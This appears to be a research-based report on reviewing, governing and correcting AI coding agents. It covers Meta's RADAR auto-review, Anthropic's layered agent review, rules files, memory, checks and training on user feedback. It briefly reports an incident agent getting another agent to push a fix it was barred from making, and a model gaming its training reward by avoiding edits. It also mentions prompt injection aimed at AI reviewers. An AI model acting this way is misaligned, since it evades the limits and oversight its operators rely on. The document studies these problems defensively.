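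FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, grades code on both hidden tests and quality. Digital Applied (2026), citing Claude Fable 5's system card, reports that the model came first on the harder set of tasks with 29.3%, more than twice Opus 4.8's 13.4%. These scores don't separate failed tests from poor quality, but they show that progress was fast and that even the best models still fell well short of the combined standard on these tasks in mid-2026.

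Tests can miss problems with the discount. An agent might write the $100 limit separately into the checkout, the confirmation email and the invoice. Every test would pass, but a developer who later raises the limit to $150 would have to find all three. The agent might also add a complete, working system for managing promotions, which somebody would then have to maintain. Extra code doesn't normally make tests fail, and tests don't cover needs that nobody mentioned, such as showing customers how much more they must spend to get the discount.

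Developers may rely on tests most when they are least able to judge the code themselves. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

A team can turn some of its standards into automatic checks, such as a ban on new libraries or a warning when the same number appears in several files. It is harder to check automatically whether the next developer will be able to understand and change the code, so someone usually has to read it.

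## Reading the code and deciding which changes a person must read

Agents now produce more code than many teams can read, and some companies let part of it through without a human reader.

### What to look for in a diff

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers compare an agent's work with the requirements, 56% inspect the diff, and 53% focus on understanding the approach. Fewer rely on automated tests (38%), another developer (21%) or another AI tool (12%). When a pull request contains a lot of AI-written code, 57% check more closely whether it is unnecessarily large or complex, and only 7% review it much like any other.

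A reviewer of the online shop's discount can start with the list of changed files. Changes to the checkout and its tests are expected, but a change to the login code or a new outside library needs an explanation. The reviewer can then check whether the $100 limit appears in only one place, whether the shop already had code for price reductions, and whether the agent altered any existing tests. As with the missing page buttons, the hardest part is noticing what is missing from the diff, such as a confirmation email that the agent forgot to update.

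Security flaws need a separate check because a feature with a flaw usually works normally. Suppose the agent also adds a box where staff can search for orders by customer name, and builds the database query by pasting in whatever someone types. An attacker could type a piece of query language instead of a name and get a list of every customer's orders. This is called SQL injection, and tests that search for ordinary names won't catch it.

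### What happens to the code

Of the lines that agents write in SWE-chat, 59% end up in a commit, developers delete 30%, and agents overwrite 8%, typically after developers push back. Developers rewrite the remaining 3% or so by hand. In vibe coding sessions, 65% of the lines end up in a commit. Baumann and colleagues point out that agents may have produced more useful code in those sessions, or that developers may have looked at it less closely.

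The security results give some reason to suspect the second. The team ran Semgrep, which searches code for known dangerous patterns, on the files in each commit before and after the change.

| Who wrote the committed code | New security findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings removed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| People and agents together | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
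| Agents (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

Vibe coding adds about one finding per 2,100 lines of code, compared with one per 8,300 lines for people working alone. When people and agents write the code together, the net increase is about the same as for people alone. A developer who works alongside the agent may notice and fix some of the flaws.

The groups may also differ in other ways. Vibe coders may be less experienced or build more websites, which offer more openings for attack. Semgrep flags some code that is harmless in context and misses many logic errors, such as a missing check that the user has permission to see a page.

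People intervene in about half of agents' pull requests on public projects, compared with more than four-fifths of those written by people. When they intervene in an agent's pull request, it takes longer and involves more changes to the code. Most of these interventions give guidance, such as limiting what the agent does or pointing out a project's conventions, and about one in six is a direct edit. Reviewers may look less closely at agents' work, so the lower rate of intervention doesn't show that it needs less correction.

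In *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) found that 2.66% of 33,580 pull requests by five agents contained at least one commit that reverted an earlier change. The rate ranged from 0.7% for OpenAI Codex to 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. A pull request counts even if the agent was undoing its own commit before anyone merged the work, so these figures don't measure how much merged work later had to be undone. The differences between agents may therefore partly reflect how many commits each one makes.

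The reasons for the reverts are more useful to a reviewer. In a sample of 500 reverting commits, the most common reasons were unintended side effects and overengineering (22.3%), code that did the wrong thing (22.1%), poor code quality (17.7%) and problems with outside libraries (12.5%). Tests seldom catch overengineering or poor quality.

### More code than people can read

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code. More than half had difficulty with large changes or changes to many files (55%) and with spotting problems in plausible-looking code (51%). Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging.

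At Meta, a diff is a proposed code change, and landing it means merging it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that over one year, significant lines per human-landed diff rose by 105.9% and diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

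Multiplying the two growth figures gives the total increase in code per developer only if both cover the same diffs. The first covers only human-landed diffs, but the second has no stated limit and may include changes that automated tools landed. If the number of human-landed diffs also grew 51%, the total is 2.059 × 1.51, or about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. If automated changes account for all of the 51% growth, the total for human-landed diffs is only about 2.1 times as many lines.

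According to figures cited in *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), developers at large organisations have traditionally spent 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. Reading 3.1 times as many lines at the same speed would take 31% to 47%.

In practice, people read less closely. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. However, 58% said they understood the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see human review as a bottleneck.

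In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed deeper scrutiny. When reviewers can't read everything closely, this may be a bigger problem than the amount of code, because they may spend their time on harmless changes and skim the dangerous ones.

### How Meta lands changes without a reviewer

Meta built a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to identify code changes that can be merged without a person reading them first. It first sorts changes by origin. Some come from fixed programs that make the same edit throughout the codebase, such as replacing an outdated function. Meta can approve such a program once and let all its changes through. Each change by a person or an AI model goes through the remaining steps separately.

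In the first of these steps, RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial reporting law, and anything that requires an additional review. For changes by people, it also excludes drafts, changes that someone has already rejected, and files on a blocklist. The author must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call team that deals with problems in the live service.

Many AI-written changes come from runbooks, which are standing prompts for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook can make changes without human oversight only if its changes have caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. Meta limits how many changes each runbook can land in a day. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that they can't change the testing system without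 human oversight.

Next, a machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score predicts how likely each change is to cause a production incident. By default, a change written by a person must score among the safest 5% to continue. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI-written changes and the safest 50% for runbooks with strong records. The limits are probably looser for AI because runbooks do routine jobs. Each organisation within Meta can set its own limits, and one effectively ignores the score for automated changes.

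A language model then reads the code itself. It looks for signs of safety, such as changes that only affect formatting, logging or documentation, and signs of risk, such as a logic error, a large structural change or a security flaw. One sign of risk is enough to send the change to a person. To approve a change, the model must place every part of it in a safe category and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

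AI-written changes that pass every check land without human review after a delay, unless a person rejects them first. When a person's change passes, the author can land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. The change skips that later review if it also passes a stricter set of checks. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer before landing it.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them (62%), with a peak of about 25,000 reviews in a day. Adams and colleagues don't give the total number of diffs at Meta, so it isn't clear what share of the company's code lands this way. Diffs that RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other diffs and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

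These comparisons are weak evidence of whether RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR picks out the safest changes. In the paper's example, a risk score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs would then cause 40% of the incidents, at less than a thirteenth of the rate among flagged diffs. Sorting by risk can therefore produce a very large gap in incident rates even if nobody reviews anything.

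A footnote provides more direct evidence. Experts examined the incidents caused by diffs that RADAR had reviewed, and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, skipping human review of these changes caused Meta few, if any, extra incidents. The result doesn't apply to the riskier changes that RADAR passes on to people.

Meta also relaxed one of its limits from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and the team reports that safety did not get worse. But the paper gives reverts and incidents only for all 535,290 diffs combined, not separately for before and after the change. A company that wants to copy the looser limit would need to check the effect for itself.

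### Anthropic's layers of review

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and the team has moved most of the reading to other instances of Claude. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the steps. Before a developer opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the earlier conversation. Each pull request then goes through automated tests on several platforms, a general review and a security review. In the general review, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on whether each finding is real. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

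A classifier then determines whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the change is merged, Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and customers get it gradually. The team puts new features behind switches so that it can turn them off quickly.

The team wants most pull requests to involve no more than one person, who can be the author. This goes further than RADAR, which waives human review only for low-risk changes. The team's approach also relies more on its ability to undo mistakes after release.

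From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of bad changes didn't necessarily fall, though. If the number of merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Counting reverts also leaves out faulty features that the team turns off or repairs with another change.

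The review agents find a lot that people had not commented on. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the agents. The agents found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. In one case, the agents caught a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said they would not have caught it themselves. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, although they may not have marked every finding they disagreed with.

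Reviews took about 20 minutes on average and cost $15 to $25 each. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds in a night.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes how the wider company divides its code by risk and keeps strict human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, several review agents each look for a narrow class of problem. A new review agent starts in "shadow mode", in which people must approve its comments, while the security team tries to slip malicious changes past it. People later check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes.

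Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai website. This is an improvement, because the checks in place at the time missed all of these bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have reached users.

Human approval has also stopped an agent from getting around its limits. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents but can't change the live code. After a model upgrade, the agent asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. A human reviewer caught the change. A reviewer who looked only at the code could have missed the problem, because the fix itself may have been good.

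Other companies that use Anthropic's review product get a more cautious version by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, this version's findings don't approve or block a pull request, so the customer's existing approval rules still apply.

### Whether people still need to review code

Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. He lists four traditional purposes of code review: finding defects, enforcing conventions, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. He says agents can serve all four faster and more cheaply than people.

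He also argues that when people review agents' code, they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval provides little assurance, and that the review queue grows as agents write more. He proposes that an independent agent review each change, and that people step in when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high. People would still decide on new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements no agent has received.

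John Allspaw, of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, replied in August with *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* (Allspaw, 2026). He objects to dividing review into separate functions and declaring people redundant once a machine can perform each one. He argues that when an experienced engineer says "I don't understand this", the confusion is itself a finding, because it suggests that the code is too complex or its purpose unclear. A language model can process the same code without difficulty, so it gives no such warning.

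Reviewers also ask whether a change is needed at all, and they know things that aren't in the code, such as last week's incident or a request from the legal department. Allspaw argues that an agent's written summary can't replace the discussion between author and reviewer, which gives both an understanding that neither had before.

The evidence from Anthropic and Meta mostly supports Monperrus on finding defects. Agents comment on many problems that people had passed over, and at Meta human review would apparently not have prevented the incidents among low-risk changes. But he also relies on benchmarks that use tests to measure whether agents have repaired bugs. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed such tests, so an agent that does well on these benchmarks may still be a poor judge of which code a project should accept.

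The LeadDev survey supports his claim that human approval can mean little, since most respondents don't understand every detail of the code. It also weakens Allspaw's argument about confusion, because a reviewer's confusion helps only if the reviewer mentions it and someone simplifies the code. Reviewers under pressure may approve the change without mentioning their confusion.

It is less clear how much human understanding matters when agents do most of the maintenance. According to InfoQ, Anthropic says that nobody has a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase, yet the share of reverted changes fell. But that result covers only a few months, and code can become hard to maintain over years. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

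The dispute over context depends on what the team has written down. Anthropic connects its review agents to past incidents, and Clinton recommends giving security agents access to chat threads and earlier reviews. An agent with this access could learn about last week's incident, but not about an agreement that two managers made over lunch and never wrote down.

Allspaw also says that experts easily notice what is missing from a change, while language models are poor at it. The experts' advantage is less clear when agents can search the whole project. In the TrueNAS project, Anthropic's reviewer found that an old bug next to the code being changed was silently erasing stored encryption keys. A person reading only the diff would have had little reason to look there. But neither a person nor an agent is likely to notice a missing requirement nobody told them about.

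His argument about shared knowledge is the hardest to test. Wang agrees that building shared understanding is one of the two jobs of code review. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring. Adams and colleagues say the trade-off between efficiency and shared knowledge is currently favourable at Meta, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. They expect this could change as RADAR covers more code, and they publish no figures on what developers have learned.

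### Agents that review their own work

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those same agents had written. A second look can catch careless mistakes, but the reviewer may share the author's misunderstandings. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, together they miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they always miss the same faults.

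Starting the reviewer without the author's conversation keeps it from just accepting the author's explanation. Giving each agent a narrow job also helps, and Clinton says agents separated this way do not share biases and blind spots. That is probably too strong when they all run on Claude. Monperrus himself warns that a model family may overlook the same kinds of security flaw it tends to write, and he suggests using different models and specialised security reviewers.

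A little evidence suggests that review by a different model helps. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a developer who blogs as paddo checked 51 cases where a second model had reviewed a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them (57%). These are one developer's logs, and a fresh review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs. A fair test would run both kinds of second review on the same changes.

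Using a different model to review the code doesn't protect against every weakness the models share. For example, someone can hide an instruction in a comment or other text in the code, telling any AI reviewer to approve the change. Monperrus describes this as a new kind of attack with no complete defence.

### Sorting changes by risk

A person should read a change when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of reading it:

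*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

Reading a change is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that a fault has got past the automatic checks, *d* is the chance that the reader would catch it, *H* is the harm it would do, measured in hours of work, and *C* is the reading time in hours. If *p* is 2%, *d* is 50% and the fault would take 10 hours to put right, the change is worth up to 6 minutes of reading. If the fault would destroy data and do harm equal to 500 hours of work, the change is worth up to 5 hours. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but rough guesses are enough to separate such different cases.

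The team can start by listing the code that a person must always review. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that changes to payments, access permissions, database structure and interfaces shared between teams should go to an engineer who owns that area. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* also calls for domain experts to review security-sensitive code, and for product managers and designers to review changes where taste matters. The list should include the test system and the review rules, because an agent could otherwise loosen the checks on its own work.

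Software can enforce the list of changes a person must read. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a project and where Claude may approve them. When several rules cover the same change, the strictest one applies.

For everything else, the team needs to know how much harm a mistake could do, whether the harm could be undone, and whether the tests would catch the mistake first. The table applies these questions to changes in the online shop, including two that belong on the list.

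| Change | Possible harm | Can the team undo it? | Would tests catch a mistake? | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a spelling mistake on a help page | Odd wording | Yes, in minutes | No | None |
| Rename a function used in several reports | Reports fail | Yes, in minutes | Almost certainly | None, or after merging |
| Redesign the product page | Customers can't find a button | Yes, but some sales are lost | Partly | One person looks at the page |
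| Add the 10% discount | Customers pay the wrong price | Yes, with refunds | In the agreed cases | One person, before merging |
| Delete old order records | Permanent loss of data | Only from a backup | Rarely | Two people, before it runs |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to risk. Renaming a function can be harmless even if it affects forty files, while Anthropic's one-line change would have broken a login system. If a pull request combines a large harmless change with a small risky one, the reviewer can ask the agent to split it so that the risky part has its own short diff.

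Whether a change can be undone depends on what it does once it runs. Reverting the change to the discount code restores the old price calculation, but it doesn't refund customers or recall emails. A switch that turns the feature off limits how long a mistake can do harm. Reviewing after the merge works for changes like the renamed function, where a few hours' delay matters little, but it can't bring back deleted records.

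Even if a coverage report shows that tests run every changed line, the tests may not check what those lines do. A better check is to have an agent break the changed code on purpose, for example by changing a discount to 20%, and see whether a test fails. If no test fails, the team should add a test or have someone read the change.

When a person reads a change, they can skip much of what the automatic checks have covered. For the discount, one person can compare the price rule and its tests with what the shop's owner asked for, then look for other places that show a price. They should also be free to send the change back if they can't follow it.

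It is safest to begin with the automatic reviewer in shadow mode, waiving human review only for the least risky changes. People can then read a random sample of the changes that would have gone through without them. If they find no serious faults in 50 changes, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. With 300 changes, the limit falls to about 1%. (A common rule of thumb divides 3 by the sample size.)

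The team also has to track the faults that reach users. Only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations did this. The team can then relax the rules for one kind of change at a time, and bring back the human reviewer for any kind that causes an incident.

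## Making a correction last beyond one session

Tang and colleagues found that failures cluster in consecutive sessions on the same project. After a session with at least one visible failure, the next session also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Every symptom tended to recur, especially malformed commands. Among pairs of failing sessions, malformed commands were about four times as common in the second session if the first had them.

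Forgetting could explain this pattern, because a new session normally starts without the previous conversation, but the pattern can also appear when no session affects the next. Suppose half of all projects have a visible failure in 60% of their sessions and the other half in 20%. A session with a failure probably comes from the first half, so the next session in the same project has a 50% chance of failure, compared with 33% after a clean session. Both figures are close to what Tang and colleagues measured. Real projects differ in how hard the code is, and developers differ in how readily they complain. A bug that takes three sessions to fix can also produce three failing sessions in a row.

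Interviews by Yan and colleagues provide better evidence of repetition. The 12 experienced users they interviewed often found that the same preferences and debugging strategies came up again, but rarely saved them, so they had to repeat similar corrections.

### Five places to store one correction

Suppose an agent adds an outside library to the online shop to format dates, and the developer replies, "do not add a new dependency without asking". A dependency is outside code that a project needs, and it can introduce security flaws or unwelcome licence terms. The agent removes the library, but the next session may start without any record of the exchange.

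The developer can write the correction in the rules file. It can also go in the agent's memory, meaning notes that software saves from one session and retrieves in another. Another option is a skill, which is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads only for a particular kind of job. An automatic check can reject a change that repeats the mistake, and the company that makes the model can use the exchange between the developer and the agent for training.

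| Place | Cost | Who benefits | How it fails | How to tell that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules file | A minute to write, then extra text in every session | Everyone who uses an agent on the project | The agent reads the rule and adds a library anyway | Run a task that tempts the agent to add one, with and without the rule |
| Memory | Little effort for the developer, but software must store and find the note | Usually one developer, possibly on several projects | The agent doesn't receive the note, or follows it on the wrong project | Repeat the task in a new session without a reminder |
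| Skill | Time to write and update the instructions | Anyone whose agent has the skill | The agent doesn't load it | Look in the log for the skill and the steps it requires |
| Automatic check | Programming, maintenance and false alarms | Everyone who works on the project | It blocks harmless changes or misses another route | Submit one forbidden change and one permitted change |
| Training | A great deal of data and computing | Everyone who uses the model | The model learns to avoid complaints | Compare models on complaints and on errors nobody reported |

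### Rules files

More than 60,000 open-source repositories contain a rules file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners, which found that 78% had changed their rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help agents finish tasks. Four agents worked on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects, using the developers' own file, a file written by an AI model, or none. Developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, and AI-written files lowered it by 2%. Either difference could be due to chance. On 300 tasks from popular projects, AI-written files again made no significant difference to the success rate. AI-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers'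 files by up to 19%.

The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned a package tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and almost never otherwise. They also read more files and ran more tests, which explains much of the cost. Many of the files included overviews of the project's layout, but these didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

These results have limited bearing on the dependency rule. The study judged agents' success by tests, which a fix can pass whether or not it adds a new library. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also several versions old. Gloaguen and colleagues do recommend using the file for specific requirements that the project doesn't already document, and the dependency rule fits that description well.

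Other evaluations have produced conflicting results. One study cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that agents with a rules file finished faster and used fewer tokens. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that earlier work reporting such savings did not control for how the file's contents reached the agent. Another study found that only explicit prohibitions helped on their own, and that randomly chosen rules did about as well as carefully chosen ones. In an experiment with 1,650 sessions, neither the file's length nor contradictions in it significantly affected how well agents followed instructions.

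Hassanzadeh Aliabadi spent six weeks recording 118 agent failures in a personal repository of notes and scripts. The main rules file grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. A size limit on that file then pushed rules into skills and other files. Total rule text tripled in 41 days, from 4,921 to 15,122 words, despite a clean-up that cut it by about a third.

Some of those rules may no longer have any effect. One told agents to read the newest log entry before quoting a past decision. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed the original task without the rule, using Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent read the newest entry first in all three runs. Three clean runs are weak evidence, compatible with a true failure rate of over 60%. But thirty runs covering five past failures took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so it makes sense to record which model made a rule necessary and repeat the test after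 an upgrade.

### Memory and skills

Storing a correction in memory saves the developer from writing a rule, but the software then has to determine where the correction applies. The shop's developer may want the dependency rule on every project, or only on the shop. A search for notes related to "export invoices as PDF" may miss one about dependencies, even though an agent might add a library for that task.

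Retrieval is only part of the problem. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 19 test tasks around the preferences behind one user's repeated corrections. They removed the preference from each request and tested different ways of giving that preference to six models.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No record of earlier corrections | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
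| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks during the work | 70.1% |

Memory helped, but agents using Mem0 still broke more than half of the preferences. Supplying only the relevant rules worked about as well as supplying all 29. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan and then failed to follow it, or treated it as less important than finishing the task. The test covers only one user's preferences, so the exact percentages may not hold for others.

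A skill can turn the prohibition into a procedure. With a skill for the shop, the agent might first look for a suitable library the project already uses, then try the language's built-in functions, and only then ask the developer about adding a new library, giving its name and licence. This is more useful than the prohibition alone, but the agent has to recognise that the job calls for the skill.

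Yan and colleagues' VibeTrace lets developers branch off from an earlier step and turns their interventions into skills. On a set of bug-fixing tasks, these skills raised the success rate from 65% to 68% and cut costs by 15.5%. The experiment measured completed tasks, so it doesn't show whether developers had to repeat themselves less.

### Checks that block the change

Most projects list their dependencies in a file. For the shop, a check can compare that file with a list of approved libraries whenever someone proposes a change. If the file includes a library that isn't on the approved list, the check stops the merge and tells the agent to ask. As with approved tests, only a person should be able to change the approved list.

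A written rule works only if the agent applies it every time it is relevant. If an agent follows a rule against adding unapproved libraries 90% of the time, and has ten occasions in a month to add one, the chance that it adds at least one is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An automated check runs on all ten occasions, whether or not the agent remembers the rule.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested this on a small scale. After creating a new skill, an agent was supposed to update the skill count elsewhere in the documentation. Without a check, it left an outdated count in all three runs. With a check, the agent's first attempt to commit failed, and it corrected the count in both runs it finished. It declined the third because of an unrelated rule about deadlines. In a larger study cited in the same paper, turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67% to 88%.

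TellOnce, a system by Zhou and colleagues, infers from a correction what rule the user wants and where it applies, then writes a check for it. It also generates examples that should pass, fail or fall outside the rule, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. TellOnce activates the check only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every example.

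In a benchmark of changing work scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a user's preferences in 55.5% of rounds when given the relevant rules as text, and in 39.2% with the full system, while its task scores barely changed. In travel planning, where the text rules alone already worked fairly well, checking reduced violations by less than three percentage points for all three models tested. On new coding tasks from *SWE-Together*, corrections learned from earlier tasks raised the quality score of Sol's first version from 37.0 to 38.6.

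The shop's dependency file can show that the agent added a library, but not whether it asked first. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that enforces rules like "ask before adding a library" while the agent works. The tool attaches the relevant rules to each step of the agent's plan. If the developer has marked a rule as strict, the agent must submit evidence that it complied, such as a piece of code or a test, before it can move on.

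In 36 sessions covering nine tasks, agents followed 51% of rules when the rules were only in the rules file, 68% when the tool also put them in the plan, and 80% under full enforcement, when the agent also had to supply evidence. Compliance rose most for rules about how to work, such as asking before installing a package, from 35% to 87%. For rules about the code itself, it rose from 59% to 75%. Full enforcement used about four times as many tokens, and the researchers ran each task only once per setup.

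In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, however, Zoro did little better than no memory on the work scenarios. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the violation rate was 99.3%, compared with 99.8% without memory. This is probably because every system in the experiments had to learn the rules from conversation, while Ma and colleagues designed Zoro for developers who have already written their rules.

Enforcing a rule can also show that it is badly worded. One participant in their user study had a rule against revealing personal information, so the agent left out a customer ID that the product needed. The participant then listed what did and did not count as personal. The dependency rule also has a loophole, because an agent could copy a library's source code into the project without changing the dependency file.

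A check can block harmless actions and still miss harmful ones. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi used one to block dangerous commands, including a Git command that discards uncommitted work. It stopped a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command, but it would have missed the command itself if the agent had put an extra option in the middle. Similarly, a check that blocks every installation command would stop the agent from installing approved libraries but miss an unapproved library added by editing the dependency file. Checking the file avoids both problems. However, installing a library can run its code on the developer's machine long before anyone proposes a merge, so a team worried about malicious libraries also needs a check before installation.

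### Training on corrections

Training a model on corrections can also help people who have never written a rule. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's next message as the training signal. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. If the same model had seen the complaint first, it would have been less likely to write the explanation.

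The method measures this difference for every token in the original answer:

*A*ᵢ = log [ *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens) ]

Here *x* is the conversation before the answer, *y*ᵢ is the token and *o* is the user's next message. Suppose the model gave a 40% probability to the token that begins an installation command, but would have given it 10% if it had seen the developer's complaint. The score is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, so training makes that token less likely in similar situations. A positive score makes a token more likely. If the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the scores are usually close to zero and the model hardly changes.

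The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 real chat conversations selected for signs of feedback. Its score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions, and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard maths and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on the hard prompts. When Qwen3-8B was trained on randomly selected conversations instead, its score on those prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. These were ordinary chats, so the gains for coding agents could differ.

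Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on its users' responses. The company converts those responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it again, in a cycle that takes about five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, March 2026). In a live comparison, this training increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. If the second figure is a relative change, it would reduce 46 pushback messages per 100 prompts to about 45. Repeated training could add to this small reduction.

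A single reward for a long session also does little to identify one bad action among hundreds. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the trainers insert a short hint at that point listing the available tools. They then train the model to act more as it would with the hint, even when the hint is absent. For the dependency rule, the hint would go just before the installation command.

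Even so, the dependency rule is poorly suited to general training. Some developers want an agent to install whatever it needs, and a model trained on the shop's preference would annoy them. It would be better to train the model to obey stated limits in general, and keep the particular limit in the project.

### Fewer complaints without fewer errors

Composer has already learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. Anyone counting only bad edits or clarifying questions could have mistaken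 the change in behavior for progress.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, and that each attempt to game the reward becomes a bug report. This works when users notice the problem. A developer who never opens the diff won't complain about an extra library. An agent that leaves the library out of its final report may therefore get fewer complaints than one that mentions it, in which case training on those reactions would reward the less honest agent. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that training on follow-up messages can reward evasive or misleading behaviour, and that their method can't by itself distinguish good lessons from harmful ones.

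A company that trains on complaints therefore needs a count of errors that doesn't depend on complaints. It can have reviewers inspect a random sample of sessions, including those where the user seemed satisfied. If complaints fall from 10 to 5 per 100 sessions but reviewers still find errors in 12 per 100, the model has become better at avoiding complaints, or users have stopped reporting problems. For the dependency rule, the automatic check can provide part of this count, because it records each attempt to add an unapproved library whether or not the developer notices.

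## How much intent can be handed over in advance

A rules file or an automatic check can stop an agent from repeating a mistake somebody has already corrected. To avoid the first correction, the agent needs information about what the developer wants before it starts. The developer may not have said what they want, or may not know yet.

### Three sources of correction

Suppose the online shop's owner wants 10% off orders of $100 or more. The developer passes this clear request on word for word, but the agent mistakenly writes code that gives no discount on orders of exactly $100.

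The owner may also want to exclude gift cards, as the shop has always done in its sales, but nobody mentions them and the agent discounts them too. The owner had this preference all along, and the agent might have found it in the code for last year's sale or guessed it from how other shops treat gift cards.

Finally, suppose the agent gets all of this right. The owner tries the new checkout with a $92 order and realises that customers should see a message saying that another $8 would earn them the discount. The request didn't include this message because nobody had thought of it yet.

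A more reliable agent would get the $100 order right, and one better at inferring intent would often get the gift cards right. An agent that only followed instructions would never have produced the message, because the owner had given no instruction about it. An agent could still have suggested it, or shown the owner a rough checkout page on the first day.

### An estimate from the logs

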